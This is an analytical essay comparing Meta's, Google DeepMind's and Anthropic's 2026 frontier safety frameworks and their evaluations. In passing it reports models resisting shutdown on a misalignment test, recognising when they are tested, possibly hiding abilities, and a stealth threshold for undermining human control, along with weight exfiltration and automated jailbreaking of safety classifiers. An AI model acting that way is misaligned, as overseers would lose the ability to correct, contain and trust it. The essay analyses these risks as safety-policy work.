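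Looking for shared points of failure is sound threat analysis, and it means Meta doesn't have to guess every way an AI system might cause harm. But Meta chose these two controls partly because it can already measure their failure. It left two others for further research. One is human overseers' ability to understand and override AI decisions. The other is containment, which fails if, for example, a model copies its weights to an outside server or acquires money and computing power for itself. Meta deferred work on containment even though it writes that losing it "fundamentally undermines" people's ability to intervene.

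### What changed from version 1.1

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), used the same chain of reasoning and nearly the same four tests. The largest changes since then are in the tiers.

| Tier | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
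| High | Model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution to any scenario: deploy |

The new wording covers more models at the critical tier. In 2025 a model counted as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", which a developer could deny whenever a rival had a similar one. The test is now whether the model "substantially contributes", which means that it is "a material factor". The threshold for the high tier probably changed less, because the old version already set it at significant uplift.

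Version 2 also removes a step that could lower a model's risk tier. Under the old rules, if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the disaster. If it found any, it would write them up as new scenarios and could move the model down to the high tier. Meta also made one cyber scenario easier to trigger by changing the target from a fully updated company network with the best available defences in 2025 to a network with defences typical of its kind in 2026.

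Meta loosened the instructions for the tiers, replacing "stop development" with "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". The old promise to stop was conditional, since work could resume once Meta had identified adequate mitigations. The new version requires Meta to implement and validate them too, but development now continues by default. The new table of tiers allows development of a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. The text below the table is stricter and requires Meta to reduce the risks to "moderate or lower".

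Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement of 8 April, calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". It doesn't mention that Meta removed the instruction to stop, although the framework's change log does. The announcement also introduces the safety evaluation of Muse Spark, a new model that Meta rated high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Under the old rules, Meta would not release a high-risk model externally, but staff were also told to reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta could arguably release the model once they had. Meta therefore removed an obstacle, or at least an ambiguity, just as it had a model to which the rule applied. The timing does not prove that the model prompted the change.

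### Did the scenarios decide the tests?

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, shows the framework in use. The link between scenarios and tests is strongest for chemical and biological weapons. Meta worked with Faculty, an outside firm, and other specialists to identify where real attackers tend to get stuck, then wrote 44 tasks about those obstacles. Muse Spark earned at least half the available marks on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. Meta had defined half marks as "possibly enabling", and concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a threat scenario. It gave Muse Spark the high rating even though an unnamed model with freely downloadable weights did about as well, which would have made the "uniquely enable" criterion very hard to meet.

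Practical limits also affected this set of tasks. Meta left out tasks for which it could not build a test within the project, and its experts disagreed about how high a score would show that the model could make a difference to a real attacker. Meta postponed a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon until a later deployment called for one. Muse Spark was at first available only in Meta's own products, where Meta judged that other outcomes mattered more.

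For Cyber 2, Muse Spark scored 79.0 percent over ten tries on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and 86.4 percent on a larger set assembled by Meta. Both scores are above the 75 percent line, so Meta went on to harder tests. It relied mainly on CyberGym, a public benchmark that it calls the "closest proxy" for finding zero-day flaws in real software. Muse Spark succeeded on 43.5 percent of the tasks on the first attempt. But in CyberGym the model receives a description of the flaw and has to construct an input that triggers it, which is easier than discovering an unknown flaw and doesn't show that the model could use the flaw to do damage. So although the scenario led Meta to the right subject, what it measured depended on an existing benchmark. Meta also doesn't say what CyberGym score would have meant high risk.

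The tests more closely matched Cyber 1, the takeover of a whole network. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran Muse Spark twenty times on each of ten simulated attacks that required moving from machine to machine. The model completed none of them, although it solved 19 of 27 exercises that each tested a single skill. Meta rated the model's cyber risk as moderate.

The gap between analysis and testing is clearer for fraud. Charlemagne Labs, another contractor, studied the costs and profits of scams for Meta and found that AI could help criminals most with tasks other than talking to victims, such as hacking and background research. But the report's new fraud benchmark measures how well a model keeps up a deceptive conversation. Meta acknowledges that this may not be the main obstacle for scammers and says it included the test because existing ones did not cover the skill. It did use the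 study to interpret the result, arguing that a model slightly better at conversation would not make scams catastrophic.

One of Meta's chosen controls showed signs of weakness in the loss-of-control tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. This is directly relevant to the scenario in which a model's behaviour in tests doesn't predict its behaviour in use. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or had influenced the launch decision.

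Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* kept the same risk ratings for a later version that coordinates several AI agents. By July, Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The updated model scored 59.0 percent on CyberGym and 0.5 percent on the simulated network attacks. Even the lower score matters, because one complete attack that sets off no alarms is enough for a high rating under the framework. Meta released the model to outside developers after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta has since moved on to a more capable series, introduced in October in *Muse Wonder* (2026).

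### Meta's answers to the five questions

1. The list of risks comes from possible disasters, filtered by what Meta can test. Meta leaves nuclear weapons off the main list for an outside reason, which is that attackers lack material more than expert information. It leaves off drone swarms and other physical systems because methods for testing them are too immature.

2. Meta describes biological and chemical attackers by skill and resources, from "small cells" with low or moderate skill to well-funded groups of experts. The cyber scenarios name no attacker. The baseline also varies. The "net new" test assumes a world without general-purpose AI, but in Meta's definition of an uplift study, the comparison group may use existing AI models.

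3. In principle, the level of a threshold depends on whether a model would contribute to a scenario. The numbers often have no such basis. As an example of acceptable risk for models with certain advanced abilities, Meta allows a score of up to 50 percent on Agentic Misalignment, a test of how often a model takes harmful actions such as resisting shutdown. Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent, while two rivals' models scored zero. Meta may not have set the limit to fit its model, but it gives no threat-based reason for 50.

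4. Safeguards must bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", which is a standard based on the danger. Meta's example of how to meet it is weaker. On a set of questions about biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when users try known tricks to get around its refusals. An attacker could therefore get unsafe answers to as many as 60 percent of the questions with such a trick, and Meta does not say why that would be too little to help him. Muse Spark did much better on the plain questions, at 98 percent. For critical models, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

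5. Meta will revise the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. It says that changes in the threat landscape could bring new attackers into scope, but it names no specific outside event that would force a revision. A major incident involving one of its models would require an update to that model's safety report.

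## Google DeepMind's framework: capability levels drawn from paths to harm

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, works backwards from harm, as Meta does, but builds its plan around a few fixed thresholds. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, Google calls most of these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that has reached one could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

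Google derives a critical level in two steps. Staff first identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then work out "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow one of them. The set has to be minimal because requiring an unnecessary ability could keep a dangerous model below the threshold. The rule dates from the framework's first version in May 2024, recorded in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

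### From past cyberattacks to a test

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the method most clearly for cyberattacks. Analysts took at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated the cost of each phase, and the team estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

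The dangerous abilities are the ones that remove the most expensive work from an attack. If phase i of the attack costs cᵢ and AI can do a share aᵢ of it almost for free, the total cost falls from Σcᵢ to Σcᵢ(1 − aᵢ). As an invented example, suppose an attacker spends $100,000 on reconnaissance and $400,000 on building tools. A model that does 90 percent of the reconnaissance saves him $90,000, while one that does half of the tool-building saves him $200,000.

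Google chose four skills to test: gathering information, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. Google and an outside company wrote 50 puzzles to test these skills, 12 of them hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard puzzles, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer exercises that simulate an attack from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

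This links the threat to the test more closely than Meta's borrowed benchmark for unknown software flaws did. Google's specialists must still review the results and judge whether the model is at the critical level, and no published score corresponds to that level. Past attacks are also an incomplete guide, because they show only which attacks were worthwhile when people had to do the work. AI might make others worthwhile, such as a separate, carefully researched deception for each of a million victims.

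For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google had much less history to work from. It drew its scenarios from published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. It describes the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain and uses them to decide which scenarios matter most. Experts then act as the attacker at each stage and compare the model's help with what they could find on the internet. When they tested Gemini 3 Pro, its help mostly saved them time.

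Google describes most of the resulting levels in terms of harm, so the "minimal set" of abilities appears in the tests rather than in the levels.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, critical | It helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Weapons, tracked | It helps the same attackers enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
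| Cyber, critical | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | It can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates of progress |
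| AI research automation, critical | It can do all the work of "any team" improving AI at Google, for about the same cost | Google's own researchers |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control if Google added no safeguards | Basic human oversight |

Only the weapons levels specify an attacker's resources. The cyber level specifies a kind of attack, although it draws on cases involving real criminals and governments.

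### Tracked levels and alert thresholds

Google added the Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to catch less extreme harm. They are easy to confuse with its alert thresholds, which concern timing. Google sets an alert threshold just below a level for more extreme harm, because a model could reach that level before its next evaluation.

Google runs "early warning evaluations", including the cyber puzzles, to see how close a model is to either kind of level. It gives the model extra software tools and computing time, since attackers might do the same. The alert threshold must be far enough below the critical level to allow for models' progress between assessments. If scores rise by five points a month and the next assessment is four months away, the threshold must be at least 20 points below the critical level. Google can test more often or move the threshold if models improve faster than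 it expected.

Google can also raise the alert threshold after a model crosses it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Its record on weapons shows that such decisions are hard to check. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, crossed the alert threshold, and Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level until it had done further analysis. Google then revised its method to estimate real-world harm more directly, and under the new method Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another, which covers practical problems in virology. A good exam score can exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory, which supports Google's reason for the change. But the change also removed an alert, and Google published too little of the harm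 analysis for an outsider to repeat it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a staff member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes Google for never explaining where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins. For weapons, that distinction is the only difference between the two levels. The assessment also calls the stealth level "notably vague".

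The reasoning behind the stealth level is one of the clearest uses of Google's two-step method. Google's researchers considered three ways a model might cause severe harm against its developers' wishes, by sabotaging code, research or decisions. They argued that each would require basic situational awareness, the ability to work out relevant facts about where the model is running, and the ability to stay hidden as well as the best humans can. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. How Google would turn such results into a decision remains vague. Until April the level was an exploratory critical one with no rule attached. It is now a tracked level that requires regular assessments of the remaining risk, but Google dropped a higher level for models that could undermine control even while people monitored their reasoning.

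### Levels measured against Google's own researchers

For AI research too, Google began with dangers outside the company. Malicious groups might find it easier to build dangerous AI, and a few countries or firms might gain a destabilising lead. AI might also advance too fast for institutions to oversee it, and developers might depend on AI researchers they had no good reason to trust. Google judged these dangers too abstract and too new to quantify, so it set the capability levels where its research suggested, "in a holistic sense", that stronger safeguards were needed.

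The threats thus explain why the levels exist, but they don't determine how capable a model must be to reach them. If "any team" means at least one team, a model reaches the level once it can replace the team with the most routine work. If it means every team, the model must be far more capable. The acceleration level depends on which past years count as the historical rate. If progress sped up by 20 percent a year, it would be about twice as fast after four years, but no year would seem dramatically faster than the one before.

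### The argument from Google's own progress

Tests can underrate a model because, as Google writes, attackers "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the company puts into testing. Google says its tests therefore have to err on the side of caution. It makes a partial exception for AI research because, as a leading AI company, it does not expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does. Google's staff should notice if a model could greatly speed up such research, so the company may use evidence of its own progress, in addition to tests, to judge whether a model is near the capability levels for AI research.

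There are good reasons to judge AI's research ability by how it performs in daily work at Google. In November 2025 Google measured this ability with RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven tasks that each take a human engineer several hours, and left out two because they needed internet access. Daily work also involves choosing research directions and rescuing experiments that fail after three weeks, which no such test covers. Judging AI by that work also avoids having to guess how test scores translate into useful research.

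However, the premise about effort is not enough to support the argument. Google expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into a workflow, so the result depends partly on who finds the best workflow. Suppose Google and four other groups with access to the same model try equally hard, and each is equally likely to find it first. There is an 80 percent chance that another group finds it before Google, even though none tries harder. Google's internal figures would then look normal until it caught up. A government that stole the model might also assign more people to the problem than Google has, and Google gives no evidence that this is unlikely.

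Human effort matters less if the model itself holds back, since a model that hid its abilities in a test could also hide them at work. Gains in research speed also take time to show up in the figures, because staff may need months to learn what a new model can do. By the time the acceleration is obvious, the model has already been in use for a while. Research may also speed up for other reasons, such as the company buying more chips or hiring more people. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but only Google can see how fast its researchers work.

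Evidence from Google's own work is therefore useful for confirming that a model has reached a level, but weaker for showing that it has not. The framework also keeps the tests, which answers part of the objection. The earlier version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) went further, letting the company base the alert threshold for AI research on its own progress "rather than on evaluation scores". Version 3.1 omits that provision, though it lets every alert threshold draw on "other sources of information".

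By October 2026, Google was reporting on more than benchmarks. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. These findings are compatible. If AI does a fifth of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job is only about 22 percent faster. The gain grows quickly as the human share shrinks, so a modest overall speedup this year is a poor guide to next year's.

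### When Google accepts a risk

A model that has reached none of the levels is considered acceptable to develop and release. Once a model reaches a misuse level, Google may release it only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. For a critical level, the body also needs a safety case. The rule for AI research levels also covers risky uses inside Google, such as using the model to automate research or build security systems. Neither rule requires these safeguards for further development. Separate conditions apply to protecting model weights.

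Google does not define "acceptable". Its reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models already offer, and how often people have tried to cause this kind of harm. They also aim for a proportionate response, "balancing safety with innovation". Google therefore weighs danger and innovation in a single judgement, whereas the IAEA wants officials to describe the attacker before they consider cost. The GovAI assessment says that Google doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

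Google can directly control how widely it releases a model. On 30 September 2026 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were selected cyber defenders, for whom Google relied on vetting instead of the usual guardrails, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026).

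The record of attempted misuse is outside evidence that informs the choice of safeguards. Safeguards must be stronger if data suggest that people often try to misuse models at a given level, and can be weaker if attempts are rare. The number of attempts is N in Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm. A company can learn a good deal by counting attempts at common crimes such as ransomware.

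A clean record is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen. If serious attempts averaged three a year, about 5 percent of years would still have none, and one success might kill thousands. The first model to reach a capability level has no record. The count of attempts also misses any that nobody detected, and it may be low because existing safeguards discourage people from trying. Relaxing those safeguards because of a low count would be the mistake that the IAEA's rule on existing defences is meant to prevent.

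### Choosing safeguards late

Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models more advanced than today's. It may therefore decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a capability level, so that staff can take account of "the threat landscape at that time". The passage on response plans in version 3.0 contained no such statement.

A company that waits to choose its safeguards can respond to the situation it actually faces and avoid spending money on a danger that has passed. A filter designed two years early might block tricks that users have abandoned and miss the ones they have since invented. In those two years, defenders might also repair the software that attackers relied on, or a new group might acquire skills that nobody expected.

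Choosing safeguards late leaves less time to prepare them. Staff can adjust a filter in days, but building a system for verifying users or rebuilding a data centre can take many months. Choosing late is safe only if the warning comes early enough to build the slowest necessary safeguard. If an alert comes six months before a model reaches the level and the safeguard takes a year, Google has to delay the release or go unprotected for six months. Google places its alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and it defines none for the tracked levels. Even if Google delays the release, the model already exists, so someone could steal it or staff could put it to risky use.

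Google recommends in advance how secure model weights should be at each critical capability level, and it prepares a response plan once a model triggers an alert. It also kept cyber safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the model was below the critical level. These steps help, but Google could also state now which attackers later safeguards must stop and how reliably, while leaving the technique open, much as nuclear regulators do with a design basis threat. Without such a standard, Google will decide how much protection is enough when it has a finished model and customers waiting.

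### Google's answers to the five questions

1. The list of risks comes from research into where severe harm is most likely, drawing on staff expertise and outside studies. Google's own ability to measure a danger also plays a part. It added manipulation in 2025, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say that the addition builds on the company's research into identifying and evaluating manipulation.

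2. Google describes attackers most precisely for weapons. For manipulation it names none, and its test measured whether 610 people recruited online changed their views or behaviour more after a chatbot argued with them than after reading flashcards. It considers misuse by its own staff but judges background checks and access restrictions sufficient. The misuse levels assume a world without generative AI as their baseline, though the decision to release a model also takes account of other companies' models.

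3. Expected harm fixes the misuse levels in principle, but Google publishes no figure for "severe". The height of the AI research levels comes from a general judgement, with Google's teams and past progress as the yardsticks.

4. Safeguards must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which is a standard based on danger. Because Google leaves that level undefined and weighs innovation in the same decision, readers can't tell whether a given safeguard is as strong as the danger requires.

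5. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, with the same grounds for an earlier review as Meta. Incidents after release may lead it to revise a model's safety case. It names no outside event that would force a change to a threshold.

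## Anthropic's policy: what safety requires and what one company will promise

Meta and Google each hold their safeguards to one standard, but Anthropic has two. Since February 2026, its policy has included a table that sets out two responses to every capability threshold, one for Anthropic and one for the whole industry. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still in force in November.

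The company column summarises what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The industry column sets out what Anthropic thinks all frontier developers would have to achieve to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
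| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Keep or improve its present protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a model can stand in for scarce specialists | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams |
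| Misaligned AI: a model that people rely on heavily could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
| Automated research: models replace or dramatically speed up top research teams | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment assessments and better testing of safeguards | A strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

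Earlier editions of the policy listed the controls that Anthropic would need at each future "AI Safety Level", or ASL. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" and keeps the labels only for protections it already uses. For future models, it names the people or AI systems that a developer must guard against, much as in a design basis threat, and asks for an argument that the safeguards will hold.

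Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this kind about misalignment. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether such a report is adequate. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge all developers' arguments, because one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

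### A specialist the attackers cannot hire

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons starts from what limits attackers. The company imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, but none of the few hundred world-leading specialists who could take such a weapon from design to use. A model reaches the threshold when it could take the place of such a specialist and the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

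Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had required that the model "significantly help" an attacker such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, and that the potential damage go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new threshold covers smaller disasters but requires a more demanding kind of help. A model that halved an expert team's work without replacing anyone might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The new threshold is easier to test, because comparing a model with a specialist is easier than deciding what counts as significant help.

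Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to defeat, whether by stealing the model's weights or by "jailbreaking" the model (tricking it into giving help it should refuse). It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. The exact level would depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible system of safety rules.

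Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, called ASL-3, to a wider range of uses. The current protections include classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content), vetting for users who need exemptions, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls that since May 2025 have not had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

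Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard continuously for known weapons and for misalignment, though it cannot guarantee this. It makes no such statement for novel weapons. Readers can therefore see where its protection may fall short, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much. It sends recommendations to policymakers, but that doesn't mean a government has agreed to provide the remaining protection, as the government does in the nuclear system.

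### The argument over the split

Until February 2026, Anthropic made one promise, which applied regardless of what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted, but anyone who acts alone ends up worse off and achieves little. Suppose that four developers contribute equally to the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops and the others continue as before, the risk falls by a quarter. If the first developer's customers and researchers move to less careful rivals, the risk falls by less and might even rise. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set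 the pace, while careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes a broader case for staying at the frontier. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful practice is possible and competition pushes other companies to adopt it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

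The main objection is that Anthropic has lowered its promise to whatever competition allows. Any developer can cite competition as a reason not to stop, and if they all do, nobody stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Anthropic's unconditional pledge was an attempt to break that deadlock. Defenders can answer that only binding rules can break it, which is why Anthropic publishes recommendations for all developers. But legislators and rivals might pay more attention to a leading company that had stopped than to published recommendations.

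Critics can also point out that Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the circumstances it feared arose. One reply is that openly changing a pledge is better than breaking it or quietly reinterpreting a threshold so that no model ever crosses it. That reply is persuasive about honesty but does less to answer the complaint about commitment, since a public pledge is useful mainly when it has become hard to keep. Anthropic has retained some promises to delay development, but they depend on what its competitors are doing. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, so readers learn little from the clarification about what Anthropic will do.

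Anthropic's conduct in the autumn showed the same gap between what it recommends and what it will do alone. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October share prospectus to mean that it would not slow down alone.

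At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. The wait and the delay still go further than the text of Anthropic's policy, which did not oblige the company to slow down at all.

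### Goals the company expects to reach

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy has required since February, lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy. Anthropic wants them to be "ambitious, yet achievable" and calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. The roadmap is meant to make departments cooperate on work that competes with commercial priorities. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

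Anthropic's goals must be achievable, so they start from what the company can do. It sets the date and scale of each goal by judging what its staff can finish. The goals also respond to outside threats. For example, Anthropic plans to automate its investigations of misuse by January 2027 because it has already seen sophisticated attempts to use its models for espionage.

One of Anthropic's security projects shows how feasibility affects the plan. Anthropic wanted to find out how it would work under extreme protection, including networks cut off from the outside world. In May it postponed the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. In October it reported that it had broadly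 achieved the substance of the goal. Staff had built prototype environments and measured how much these reduced productivity, but had given less attention to the matching physical security.

Anthropic met another goal early, which was to find jailbreaks as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 2027 and finished in October 2026. Its automated system attacked three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, using the same eight questions given to the human participants. It matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. The system took a day or two, while the human programme had taken weeks or months.

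This is an improvement in testing, but only relative to the best test Anthropic already had. Anthropic had set the goal because it might someday face attackers more sophisticated than its reward programme could simulate, and beating the programme's participants doesn't show that the new system matches a government's team. The result is also a warning, since attackers with good models of their own could try to automate the same search.

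Anthropic retired a third goal, on keeping its models in line with the constitution it publishes for them, although it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data for conflicts with the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic keeps the old goals online next to their outcomes, so readers can see all these changes. This makes it harder for the company to drop a goal unnoticed, but does not oblige it to meet its goals.

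### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research starts from a threat to the world outside the company. AI that could do the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics or weapons might quickly upset the balance of power between countries. At present, Anthropic tests only for the ability to do AI research. It gives one reason based on the threat, that faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly, and one practical reason, that AI research is easier to assess.

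A company can cross this threshold in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those people cost. This avoids the ambiguity in Google's phrase "any team", but it is very hard to meet, because models that could replace everyone except ten people would not qualify. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose a factor of five.

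The second way is for AI progress to become twice as fast for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Anthropic illustrates this with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Gains multiply from year to year, so the pace has doubled when one year brings the 81-fold gain (9 × 9) that normally takes two. If a normal year multiplies the total by G, a year at r times the normal pace multiplies it by Gʳ.

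Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling the amount of work people do. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This doesn't imply that progress is eight times as fast, because the extra code might be less useful or experiments might have to wait for computing power.

#### Two revisions in 2026

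Anthropic had trouble with an earlier version of this threshold, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

The February edition referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress.

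In July, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude a case that the April wording would have counted. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, perhaps because good ideas had become scarcer, but help from AI kept it steady. The April wording compared progress with a world in which AI contributed little, so AI would have counted as doubling the pace. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The revision also changed the condition that the trend "could lead" to further acceleration to one that it "seems likely" to.

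Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of a loop in which AI improves AI ever faster, and that a steady pace is not evidence of such a loop. This reasoning follows from the threat it has in mind. But both changes also make the threshold harder to cross, and a company whose models do half its research depends on them even if its overall pace is unchanged. The row on misaligned AI may cover part of the danger from this dependence, because it applies to models that people rely on heavily.

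#### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic was already close to the threshold by the time of the July revision. In its August report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR worked from the unredacted report and calculated that the figures in it imply a factor of 1.97. With Anthropic's example numbers, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

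The uncertainty is far larger than this gap. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's study of Anthropic estimated recent progress at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times that pace. In Anthropic's example, the ends of that range would mean yearly gains of 17-fold and 729-fold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

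Anthropic soon reached the same conclusion in a different way. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's share prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the pace of the company's research.

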